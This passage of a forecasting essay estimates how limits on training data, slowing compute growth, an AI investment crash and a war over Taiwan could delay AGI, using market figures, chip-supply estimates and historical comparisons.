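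A well-known objection is that models get worse when they learn from their own output. In a 2024 experiment, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a model on unfiltered text from the one before. The models gradually forgot rare cases and ended up producing nonsense. Checking answers, however, adds information the model didn't have about which of its attempts were right.

Yang Yue and colleagues raised a better objection in 2025, when they compared language models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when both had many attempts, often hundreds. Training had apparently made the models better at finding answers they could already reach, without expanding the range of problems they could solve. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* makes the same point and concludes that a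 shortage of human text could still hold AI back, because the abilities have to come from pretraining.

This year's mathematical proofs are evidence on the other side. With unlimited attempts, an untrained model might also find a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture by chance, but it could need an astronomically large number of them. If so, finding such answers reliably is as good as a new ability. Genewein and colleagues think models could get past the data shortage fairly smoothly by learning from their own actions, in simulations and in the real world.

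That is already believable for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, but much less certain for work that nobody can check quickly. Reinforcement learning also gets less information from each token. In pretraining, the model can learn from its prediction of every token, while in the simplest form of reinforcement learning it gets one score for an attempt that may be 100,000 tokens long. As tasks grow from hours to months, each score takes more compute to obtain. The lack of good feedback on long tasks therefore seems a more serious data shortage than running out of internet text.

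### Why growth should slow around 2028 to 2030

*AI in 2030*, a later report from Epoch AI, still argues that the growth in compute, data and energy can continue until 2030. There are several reasons to think it can't continue for long after that, and it may slow sooner.

The leading companies have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, as in an illustration by Epoch AI, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry does. For them to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks only a dramatic acceleration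 of the whole economy could support that.

Customers compete with researchers for the same chips. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce it was growing 3.4-fold. The demand figure is rough, because it comes from indirect evidence such as the number of tokens Google processes. In an earlier study, Epoch AI found that training, experiments and serving users each took about a third of AI's electricity. If users' share rose to two-thirds, the compute left for research would halve, which would set research back by seven or eight months of growth at the current rate of threefold a year. Some of that loss would be temporary, because paying customers also help finance new chips.

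*Slowdown After 2028* makes the gloomiest prediction, that growth in training compute will become three to four times slower sometime between 2027 and 2029. Repeating the increase from the six or so years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years. If compute had been growing fourfold a year, growth three and a half times slower would be about 1.5-fold a year, which is roughly what better hardware provides by itself. The prediction therefore amounts to assuming that spending on training stops rising.

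Even then, compute would keep growing. Suppose annual spending on chips stopped growing just after a year in which the world's stock of compute had tripled, and a dollar bought 30% more compute each year. The stock would still grow by 87% in the next year and by 60% in the year after, if companies kept their old chips running. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to stall in 2029.

Slower growth makes AGI less likely in any given year. Many forecasters conclude that if AGI hasn't arrived by about 2030, it could take much longer. To estimate roughly how much longer, suppose AGI needs between today's effective compute and ten billion times as much. That range contains ten tenfold steps, and suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive during any of them. Effective compute now grows 11.25-fold a year, which is slightly more than one step. If three years pass at that rate without AGI, about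 6.8 steps will remain at the end of 2029.

| What happens from 2030 | Yearly growth in effective compute | Chance of AGI in 2030 | Years until even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues | 11.25 times | 15% | 3.3 |
| Spending stops rising | 4.5 times | 10% | 5.2 |
| Spending stops rising and methods improve more slowly | 2.1 times | 5% | 10.6 |

The last row uses Whitfill and colleagues' link between compute and better methods. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, the slowdown adds about two years to the median in the milder case and about seven in the harsher one. Either delay could be shorter if AI systems take over enough of the research to keep methods improving without much new hardware, as METR's measurement at Anthropic suggests they might. If AGI needs more than ten further steps, the delay could easily exceed a decade.

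## Could the money run out?

If spending on AI levels off around 2030, compute will still grow for years. A financial crash could cut spending sooner and much more sharply. AI companies are vulnerable to a crash because they pay for computing power long before they earn anything from it. They borrow or sell shares, order chips and put up buildings. They then wait a year or more for the machines to start running before they can train a model and sell access to it.

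Each generation of models also costs much more than the last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the computing cost of the largest training runs at about $500 million, and the next generation's at $1 billion to $10 billion. If these investments don't bring in revenue, companies may cut spending sharply, and progress would depend more on better methods.

### Spending, debt and revenue in late 2026

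Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, more than double what they spent a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). That was $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. Only Microsoft's operations brought in enough to cover its spending.

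The four companies other than Oracle may spend $740 billion in 2026, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026) puts American GDP at $31 trillion, so the spending would equal about 2.4% of GDP. The comparison is rough, because some of the money goes abroad or into things other than AI. About three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre is computer equipment, much of it imported, and imports don't count towards GDP.

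Debt pays for a growing part of this. The big cloud companies now issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1% in 2024, according to International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures in The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*.

Revenue is also growing, but unevenly. Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, about 13 times as much as a year earlier, according to The American Conservative's *Anthropic Completes Biggest IPO in History* (2026). WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half, with an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion. The third quarter must therefore have brought in nearly $17 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion.

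In November Anthropic and its founders sold $81 billion of shares in the largest public offering ever, and the company ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). The shares later fell below the offer price, then climbed to 45% above it by early December.

OpenAI is in a weaker position. In December, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November. That was about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's own forecast. Fortune also described its revenue growth as stagnating. Two flat months after a disappointing model don't establish a trend, and OpenAI's sales had surged after it launched GPT-6 in September. But OpenAI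 loses far more money than Anthropic and has less time to wait for a recovery.

### Why investors might stop paying

The simplest argument for a crash is that revenue can't catch up with spending. Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics estimates that the major AI companies would need about $2 trillion of revenue by the early 2030s to justify spending at this level, and thinks that very unlikely (CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026)). OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $117 billion a year. To reach $2 trillion by themselves in five years, they would have to grow about 76% a year. Few companies of this size have ever grown so fast for so long, but Google, Microsoft and others also sell AI, and their revenue would count toward the total.

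The richest buyers are also using up their spare cash. In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta spent $496.7 billion, while their operations generated $498 billion in cash, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Spending had risen 93% in a year, but operating cash had risen only 24%. If both grew at those rates for another year, spending would be about 55% higher than operating cash. Alphabet and Meta have already stopped buying back their own shares, on which they spent more than $66 billion in the same months of 2025.

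AI companies and their suppliers also finance one another. Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's stock alongside the November offering, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz's *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. If Anthropic spends that money on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia's sales rise by $10 billion although no outside customer has paid anything. Realtid's *IMF*, a Swedish summary of the fund's October stability report, describes 14 such deals since 2023. Investors put about $300 billion of equity into financially weaker AI companies, alongside $650 billion of debt, and received promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. If one large AI company fails to pay, several of its suppliers lose both a customer and an investment.

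Chips are also poor security for a loan. If performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year, in three years a new chip will do 3.3 times as much for the money, so a buyer should pay at most 30% of the original price for the old one. The IMF (2026) ran a scenario analysis of this risk in April. The shortage of AI chips hides the problem for now, because customers will rent even old models at a good price. A crash would end the shortage just as lenders were trying to sell the chips.

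### Why they might carry on

The sceptics' record is poor so far. In December 2025 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* argued that marketing had vastly exaggerated what AI could do. Revenue has since beaten even aggressive forecasts. The scenario *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion by September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion. Most of that can't be circular, because it comes from customers who pay to use Claude.

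Those customers seem willing to keep spending. PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies between May and July, and none of them planned to cut their AI budget. Professional investors are more nervous. In a Bank of America survey in November, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft can also absorb large losses. The rating agency Moody's has little doubt about their credit for now, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026). Anthropic sold its shares during the Nasdaq index's worst November since 2008, when Nvidia lost a quarter of its value (CzechCrunch's *Z premianta otloukánek, OpenAI zaostává*). Investors still ordered nearly seven times the shares on offer, so the company with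 the fastest-growing sales could still raise money in a falling market.

It therefore looks likely that one or two companies will cut spending, and considerably less likely that the whole industry will collapse. But growing debt makes a collapse more likely than it was a year ago. In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, said companies were still financing the boom mostly without loans.

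### What a crash would stop

A funding shortage would probably first hurt the companies that depend on new money. OpenAI has committed to buying about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, that is nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its current revenue. The $130 billion on its balance sheet would cover about eight months. The actual payments probably start lower and then rise, but OpenAI still has to grow very quickly or keep raising money.

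If it could do neither, it would have to cancel or renegotiate. Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, would suffer next, and S&P already rates its debt one notch above junk. When the Journal's story came out, Oracle's shares fell by more than 5%, and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell by 7.5%.

In a crash, builders would first cancel the data centers they hadn't started, since that costs little. They would probably finish most of the sites that already had power and chips. Chip and memory makers would then postpone new factories, and the effects could outlast the crash. A factory takes three years or more to build, so one cancelled in 2028 would be missing in 2031, when demand might have returned.

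Chips already installed would stay in use, because electricity is only a small part of their cost and a bankrupt owner's creditors would earn more by renting them out than by switching them off. Rents would fall, which would help any laboratory that still had cash. Even a $10 billion training run would cost less than 1.5% of what the four largest spenders are investing this year. Companies could lose most of their budgets and still afford today's largest training runs, but they couldn't keep making them several times larger.

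Google and Microsoft would almost certainly continue, because they have other profitable businesses, and Anthropic has the money from its share sale. OpenAI might have to accept a takeover. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua. It would surely have to spend less. Researchers from failed companies could move to the surviving ones within weeks.

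Governments would probably protect banks before they rescued any AI laboratory. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, saying that other companies would replace any leading developer that failed. The American government might change its position if a crash seemed to give China the lead. It had already taken a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and it could keep a few large projects going with military contracts or cheap loans.

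### What survived the telecoms bust

In the late 1990s American telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre, expecting internet traffic to grow much faster than it did. Lenders lost confidence after 2000. In 2002 WorldCom filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history, and most of the new fibre was still unused. The industry's annual investment roughly halved between 2000 and 2003, and two decades later it was still below its peak. The Nasdaq took 15 years to regain its March 2000 high.

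The technology did much better than the investors. WorldCom's network kept running through the bankruptcy, and Verizon bought the company in 2006. Internet traffic continued to roughly double every year, and cheap capacity made it easier to start services such as YouTube in 2005. The wider economy had only a shallow recession (Carrier Management, 2025, reporting on the IMF's comparison with the AI boom).

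Relative to GDP, the AI investment boom is now nearly as large as the internet boom of the 1990s. Mint's *U.S. economy set to deliver remarkably resilient third quarter growth* reports that AI-related capital spending has risen by about 1.2% of GDP since early 2020, compared with 1.5% over the same stretch of the internet boom.

The comparison is less reassuring for AI progress than it first looks. Internet companies could grow for years on fibre that others had already paid for, and fibre lasts for decades. AI developers have so far needed several times more compute each year, and today's chips will be badly outdated by the early 2030s. But customers are already using nearly all the chips that companies can install, so investors would have a reason to return much sooner than they did to telecoms.

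### How long would the delay be?

Even without a crash, spending is likely to grow more slowly. Capital Economics expects it to rise from about $800 billion in 2026 to $1 trillion in 2027, a factor of 1.25, compared with 2.5 a year over the past decade. If spending kept growing at that slower rate while hardware and methods improved as before, effective compute would grow about 5.6-fold a year, and a thousandfold gain would take four years instead of just under three.

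For a crash, suppose that spending on chips halves at once, stays there for three years and then grows at its old pace. Compute had been tripling every year, and a dollar buys 30% more of it each year. By the end of the slump, the amount of compute that companies add each year would be below the old trend by a factor of

2 × (3 / 1.3)³ ≈ 25,

which is 2.9 years of growth. The delay to AGI also depends on whether methods, which have been improving threefold a year, keep doing so:

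| Length of the slump | Delay if methods keep improving | Delay if methods slow as much as compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.5 years | 2.9 years |
| 5 years | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 10 years | 4.1 years | 8.2 years |

Whitfill and colleagues calculate that methods adjust to a change in compute growth within months rather than years, which makes the estimates in the last column more plausible. If AI systems do more of the research, the estimates in the middle column become more plausible. A slump of three to five years would therefore delay AGI by roughly one and a half to four and a half years. Even on the harsher assumption, a ten-year delay would require a slump of more than twelve years. Telecoms investment stayed low for that long, but mainly because the industry already had more fibre than it could use.

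Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance that a severe depression pushes AGI past 2043 at 5%. They model this on the Great Depression, when American patent applications fell by more than 40% and didn't recover until the 1960s. But investment in AI can collapse without a depression, as telecoms investment did, and their list of possible setbacks has no separate entry for that. They also expect transformative AGI, if it comes by 2043, to come late in the period. If it is equally likely to arrive at any time in the last five years before the deadline, a three-year delay would push it past the deadline 60% of the time. With a one-in-four chance of a crash that causes such a delay, the chance of missing the deadline because of a crash would be 15%, three times their estimate. For someone who expects AGI by 2030, even 5% is too high, because the crash would have to come very soon and delay AGI by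 more than a decade.

How long a crash would delay AGI depends as much on its cause as on its depth. The IMF sees growing evidence for two possible triggers: AI may need less investment than companies expected, or it may bring smaller economic gains. If cheaper methods caused the crash, share prices could collapse while AGI came closer. If customers stopped paying because AI couldn't do long, unsupervised work, that missing ability would already have been delaying AGI. A forecaster who then added the full length of the slump would be counting some of the delay twice.

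## What would a war over Taiwan do to AI development?

A war over Taiwan could close or destroy the factories that make nearly all AI chips. China regards Taiwan, a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people, as its own territory and has never ruled out taking it by force.

### How much comes from Taiwan

Taiwan makes 90% of the world's high-end chips, according to Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips to depend less on Nvidia, but TSMC makes those chips too. OpenAI also chose TSMC to make its first AI chip, Jalapeño, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* reports.

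Advanced packaging is just as concentrated. TSMC does 90% of it, and in June 2026 the company still fell about 20% short of demand, according to Domino Theory.

Taiwanese companies also build over 90% of AI servers (Business Sweden's *Taiwan’s Leadership in the Global AI Supply Chain Stays Firm*). A war would stop a smaller share of production than that, because Foxconn and its rivals assemble many of their servers in Mexico and the United States. But most of the chip and packaging plants are in Taiwan.

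### What factories elsewhere could supply

TSMC already has one factory working in Arizona. In October it said that a second should start there in the third quarter of 2027, and that a Japanese factory should start making 3-nanometre chips, a recent generation, in 2028 (聯合新聞網, *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看*, 2026). But *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that the company plans another 13 advanced factories and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, and only five or six abroad. So its dependence on the island will probably not fall much this decade.

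AI used only 12% of advanced wafers in 2025, or roughly 400,000 of the 3.2 to 3.5 million that Epoch AI estimates went into chips that year. TSMC planned its first Arizona factory for 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year. If AI's wafer use doubled in 2026, that factory could cover about 30% of it, provided Apple and other customers gave up their share.

Samsung in South Korea also makes advanced chips, and Intel began mass production of its most advanced chip in Arizona in 2025, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. But each manufacturer's process has its own rules, so engineers would have to adapt Nvidia's designs, make new masks (the stencils for printing the chips) and work through the early defects, which would probably take a year or more.

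Packaging is the weaker point. AllMind AI's *AI's next bottleneck* reports that TSMC ships all its chips to Taiwan for packaging, including those made in Arizona. In January, TSMC was still applying for a permit to build a packaging plant in Arizona, according to Focus Taiwan. Intel already packages chips for Amazon and could take some of the work. But if Taiwan were cut off tomorrow, hardly anyone elsewhere could package the AI processors that TSMC could still make in Arizona.

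### A quarantine or blockade

In a quarantine, the Chinese coast guard would inspect ships and turn some back, while most trade continued. A blockade would close the island's ports and perhaps its airspace. The Irish Times' *War games around Taiwan* (2026) describes a "blockade by fire", which could cut off Taiwan while minimising the disruption to others. China has a reason to limit that disruption, because about a fifth of world trade passes through the Taiwan Strait (Fakti.bg's *US intelligence*).

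Finished chips are light and leave by plane, so a quarantine that spared air traffic might hardly affect AI companies at first. In a full blockade, fuel would run short first. Taiwan imports more than 90% of its energy, generates nearly half its electricity from gas, and stores less than two weeks' worth of gas. Coal stocks would last longer, and the government could cut off homes before factories. But chip factories run day and night and need imported chemicals as well as power, so most would probably stop within a month or two.

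The best-known estimate of the economic damage comes from a confidential study that the Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned from the consultancy McKinsey in 2022 and that Mickle made public in February 2026. McKinsey estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American economic output by 11%, twice the fall in the 2008 recession, and China's by 16%. Many of the largest American technology companies had enough chips to operate for several months before their businesses would break down.

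AI developers would probably run out of new chips sooner. The study predates the AI boom, and customers now buy AI chips as fast as manufacturers can make them, so nobody has much of a stockpile. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers make the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and package it about 8 weeks before. If only the wafer factories stopped, packaging plants could keep working on existing processors for around two months. A blockade that also stopped flights would trap those processors on the island, and deliveries would end within weeks.

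Data centres outside Taiwan would keep running. If the world's stock of AI chips has kept tripling every year, it now equals nearly 60 million H100s, about three times what the training run Epoch AI envisions for 2030 would need. But no single company owns enough chips for that run, and customers are using most of them.

If China lifted the blockade with the factories intact, nobody would need to replace them. When a winter storm cut the power to Samsung's factory in Texas in February 2021, production took about six weeks to return to normal. Taiwan's factories might take several months after a long blockade, with supply chains broken and many foreign engineers gone. Companies would also struggle to decide whether to build factories elsewhere, because they would waste their money if the crisis ended quickly and lose a year if they waited and it got worse.

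### An invasion

An invasion would probably stop production and exports within days. Much of Taiwan's chip industry is in Hsinchu, next to the beaches that Mickle describes as the best place for an amphibious assault. Factories that escaped the fighting would still need staff, power, Japanese chemicals and Dutch machines that only the manufacturer can properly maintain.

Even if China won, it would probably not gain a working TSMC. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that one side or the other would destroy many of the factories. It adds that much of TSMC's advantage depends on its engineers, including a few with critical knowledge, and that they might refuse to cooperate.

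Existing AI chips would keep working, but there would be few replacements for those that broke. The industry would be limited to what factories in Arizona, South Korea and Japan could make, and it would compete for those chips with phone makers, carmakers and armed forces. Governments would probably decide who got them. AI laboratories might get a large share if leaders saw AI as a weapon, or a small one if hospitals and power grids came first.

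Packaging capacity could recover faster than wafer production. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity nearly fivefold in two years, but it had experienced staff and suppliers close by. Companies starting elsewhere would be slower and might need two or three years to reach a useful scale. A new wafer factory takes three years or more, as TSMC's first one in Arizona did even with help from engineers from Taiwan.

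### Sanctions without major fighting

Suppose China seized one of Taiwan's small outlying islands, or imposed a quarantine, and the United States responded with sanctions instead of force. Chip sales to China would stop first. Chinese companies would also lose access to the American chips they rent in data centres abroad. TSMC would keep supplying everyone else, and data centres in America would run as usual.

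China could retaliate by withholding materials. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths and makes nearly all its gallium, a metal used in some chips. In October 2025 it announced export controls on rare earths that extended to chipmaking, then suspended them a month later. New refineries would take years to build, but chipmakers need only small amounts and can afford very high prices. They would probably find enough in existing stocks and from smaller suppliers, so a delay of more than a few months seems unlikely.

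Sanctions can hold back a country for much longer if it can't make its own chips. Kumar (2026) says in *The Endless Chip War* that America crippled the Soviet Union's ability to develop modern precision-guided weapons by denying it chip technology. But the companies closest to AGI are American, so sanctions on China alone would barely change when AGI first arrives.

A settlement could also move chips between the two countries. The essay on war timelines warns that China might use Taiwan's output as leverage, and that Washington might loosen its export controls to end a crisis. China would then have more compute, while the world's total would have fallen very little.

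### How long would AGI be delayed?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect that losing TSMC would delay transformative AGI by "a handful of years". In the discussion of their paper, Sanders listed the reasons for the delay. Nvidia would have to bid for space in Samsung's factories, and Samsung would have to get out of existing contracts. Engineers would have to adapt the chip designs and fix early manufacturing problems. Then the industry would have to build new factories to replace TSMC's volume, while investors wondered whether the war would spread.

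Sanders doubted in 2023 that Nvidia would outbid Apple for scarce capacity. That doubt no longer holds, because Nvidia is now the world's most valuable company and its customers are desperate for chips. Sanders also described a future in which AI already used both TSMC's and Samsung's factories, leaving nowhere to move production. If AI's use of advanced wafers keeps doubling, that point could come around 2029. If war came before then, AI companies could replace some of their lost supply by taking wafers from phone makers.

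Other estimates vary widely. The essay on war timelines cites one report estimating that other manufacturers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion in which world processor production falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Twenty months looks too short, because matching TSMC's technology is much quicker than matching its output. But 15 years looks too long, because the companies that make chipmaking machines are mostly in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and they would survive. TSMC is spending $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity this year, according to 聯合新聞網, and after an invasion the machines it would have bought could go to factories in other countries. Five years seems a reasonable guess for how long the industry would take to return to its old output.

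If the world added almost no AI chips for a while, and production then resumed at its old level and grew as before, the delay to AGI could be shorter than the gap in chip supply. Computing power has been tripling every year and methods have been improving threefold a year, so each provides half of the growth in effective compute.

| Gap in the supply of new AI chips | Delay if methods keep improving | Delay if methods stop improving without new chips |
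|---|---|---|
| 9 months (a long blockade) | 4 to 5 months | 9 months |
| 20 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 5 years | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 15 years | 7.5 years | 15 years |

Factories outside Taiwan would keep adding some chips, which would shorten these delays. People who expect better methods to make up for lost hardware can point to METR's finding at Anthropic. Researchers could run many experiments on the tens of millions of chips already installed. But they would have to share those chips with paying customers, and an economic crisis on the scale McKinsey described would leave less money for research. A delay of two to four years after an invasion therefore seems most likely. A ten-year delay would require a gap of at least ten years, which is hard to believe unless the war also stopped chipmaking in South Korea, Japan or the United States.

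A war might even bring AGI forward. One commenter, considering AGI by 2043, put the chance of this at about 20%, but higher if the war started by 2030 and close to zero if it started in 2041. This is presumably because an early war would leave time for governments to rebuild the chip industry on a larger scale and pay for an urgent AI programme. That is possible, but only if the extra spending does more than replace what the war destroyed.

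### Who would be ahead afterwards?

America depends on Taiwan more than China does, and the difference may grow. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Chinese regulators are considering barring Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having their advanced chips made in foreign factories, including TSMC's. If they do, China's AI companies would lose less in a war. China's own chip factories would probably survive the war unless the United States bombed them.

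But America would start with far more computing power. Huawei accounts for only a small share of the world's AI compute, as Taipei Times (2026) reports, while Nvidia accounts for 60%. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose American companies have the equivalent of 45 million H100s when the war begins and Chinese companies have 5 million. Suppose also that Chinese factories add 2 million in the first year and double their output every year. China would then have 35 million after four years and 67 million after five, so it would take the lead in the fifth year if America had added nothing. But by then, TSMC's Arizona factories, Intel and Samsung should be supplying a lot of chips.

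The United States would probably keep its lead through a short chip shortage, and might extend it at first by ending all sales to China. A shortage of five years or more would favour China. The gap between the two countries' best models is only months, so China might not need as much compute to catch up.

### How likely is a conflict, and when?

For years American officials worried most about 2027. In 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then the US commander in the region, told senators that the threat to Taiwan could materialise within six years. American officials believe that President Xi Jinping told the Chinese military to be ready by 2027, though that doesn't mean he planned to attack. In March 2026 US intelligence agencies reported that China's leaders did not plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timeline, according to Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027*.

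Retired navy captain Brent Sadler objected, in Fox News' *US intel softens on China threat, says no Taiwan invasion planned*, that intentions can change overnight and that China's growing military capability matters more. That is a good reason not to rely on the finding for long. But purges have left only two active officials, including Xi, on the seven-member commission that runs China's military. Its forces also lacked the joint training they would need for a blockade or invasion, according to a March briefing from the Estonian research centre ICDS (2026).

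By October, American officials considered an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely (The Straits Times, *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline*, 2026). They cited the purges and Taiwan's 2028 election, which Beijing hopes will produce a friendlier government. They expect the danger to rise if the ruling Democratic Progressive Party wins a fourth term, especially under President Lai Ching-te. In late November, Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, also named 2028 as the year to worry about (Il Giornale, *Navi da guerra, pontoni d’assalto e lo spettro dell’invasione*). Lai's party has just made large gains in local elections, although it failed to unseat the opposition in key cities (Ha, *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, 2026).

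Forecasting markets and websites give numbers, though some are old:

| Forecast | Date | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Early 2025 | Invasion before 2030 | 25% |
| Metaculus | Early 2025 | Invasion before 2035 | 35% |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | Invasion before 2028 | 10% |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | Full blockade before 2030 | 40% |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | Full blockade before 2035 | 70% |
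| Polymarket | June 2026 | Invasion by the end of 2027 | 15.5% |
| Polymarket | July 2026 | Invasion by the end of 2027 | 13% |

The Metaculus figures come from two versions of the page *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?*, one by Metaculus (2022) and a later one by casens (2022). TradingPedia's *Crude Falls as Iran Peace Hopes Grow, Taiwan in Focus* (2026) and Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* give the Polymarket prices. In mid-2026 or earlier, bettors on Manifold, which uses play money, gave higher odds of an invasion, with 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030.

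The market prices are probably somewhat too high. In July, someone certain that China wouldn't invade by the end of 2027 could bet 87 cents to get back a dollar, a return of 15% over 17 months. That is a small reward for locking up money and trusting the market to pay, so few people would bother to correct a price that was a few points too high. The blockade figures come from only 90 forecasters, compared with 886 for the invasion figures in November 2025.

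Specialists also consider a blockade easier than an invasion. In a survey that the Center for Strategic and International Studies published in January 2024, about 80% of American experts thought China could carry out a blockade, but only 27% thought it could carry out an amphibious invasion. Those answers are about ability, so they can't be turned into yearly probabilities of either.

Taking all this together, a 3% chance of invasion in 2027 and 5% a year from 2028 seems reasonable. It fits the American officials' view and gives 32% by the end of 2034, close to the older Metaculus figure. The chance that an invasion comes before AGI then depends mainly on when AGI would otherwise arrive:

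| AGI would otherwise arrive at the end of | Chance of an invasion first |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% |
| 2029 | 12% |
| 2034 | 32% |

Someone who shares the AI Futures Project's new forecasts can mostly ignore Taiwan, because they expect AGI to arrive just as the risk of an invasion rises. For someone who expects AGI in the mid-2030s, the possibility of an invasion that delays it by two to four years would add roughly 8 to 15 months to the average forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose median forecast is 2050, has far more reason to worry. At 5% a year, the chance of an invasion by the end of 2049 would be 69%, though few people would expect the risk to stay that high for two decades.

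These averages are a little too high, because an invasion shortly before AGI would delay it less. If AGI were six months away and methods kept improving, the remaining progress would take about a year without new chips, a delay of only about six months. But if the approach of AGI makes war more likely, the risk for the early dates is higher than the table shows.

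## Would a world war or another global catastrophe stop the research?

A war that spread beyond Taiwan could also close the factories in South Korea, Japan and the United States that would otherwise replace some of the lost chips. Armies might attack data centres and power stations, and governments might move researchers to other work. But governments at war buy technology they would not pay for in peacetime. The two world wars harmed research in some ways and helped it in others, and economists have measured some of the effects.

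### Science in the two world wars

Before 1914, scientists in rival countries read one another's journals and met at conferences. The First World War delayed the journals and ended most of the meetings, and Allied scientists then boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues until 1926. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the damage using lists of the world's professors and papers from 160 leading journals. The share of citations that went to recent work from enemy countries fell by about 85%. Citations to the enemy's pre-war work did not fall in the same way, so scientists probably left out the recent research because they didn't know about it, rather than from spite.

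Iaria and colleagues then compared scientists who had depended on foreign research with those who had not. American biochemists had relied on the best work from abroad, while American biologists had relied mostly on work done at home. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. Scientists cut off from foreign work also made fewer discoveries that earned Nobel nominations. Output fell most among the scientists who had been most productive.

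A whole field working at 70% of its normal pace from 1914 to 1926 would have lost 3.6 years of progress. AI would probably lose less, because anyone can download a published paper and the leading companies already hide their best methods from one another. Losing people could matter more. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China. A war between the United States and China could drive many of them out of American laboratories.

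During the Second World War, the American government funded research on a larger scale than ever before. From 1940 to 1945, its Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 contracts, worth over $9 billion in 2022 prices, for work including radar, rockets and penicillin. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) grouped patents by county and technology, then compared the groups that received a lot of this money with those that received none. Patenting had followed similar trends in both before the war, but by 1970 the most heavily funded groups were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than the unfunded ones. Later government contracts helped, but most of the growth seems to have come from new companies and inventors gathering where the wartime work had been done.

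Factories, however, became less efficient. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, calculates that total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and machinery) in American manufacturing rose 3.05% a year from 1929 to 1941, then fell 1.4% a year from 1941 to 1948. That left it 27% below its earlier trend. Factories had switched suddenly to tanks and bombers, materials ran short, and after the war the factories stopped making most of what they had just learned to make.

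Sceptics point out that workers got much faster at building each model of aircraft. Field replies that every new model undid some of the gain. The B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as the B-24, and no market price shows whether it was three times as good. Comparing 1941 with 1948 avoids most of this problem because both were peacetime years. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) also reports that productivity fell by 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945, but that figure is much less certain.

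Both findings can be true, because the war sped up the technologies that the armed forces wanted while manufacturing as a whole got worse at turning labour and machines into goods. Armed forces would certainly want AI, but AI also needs a huge manufacturing industry to supply chips and power equipment.

### Early computers
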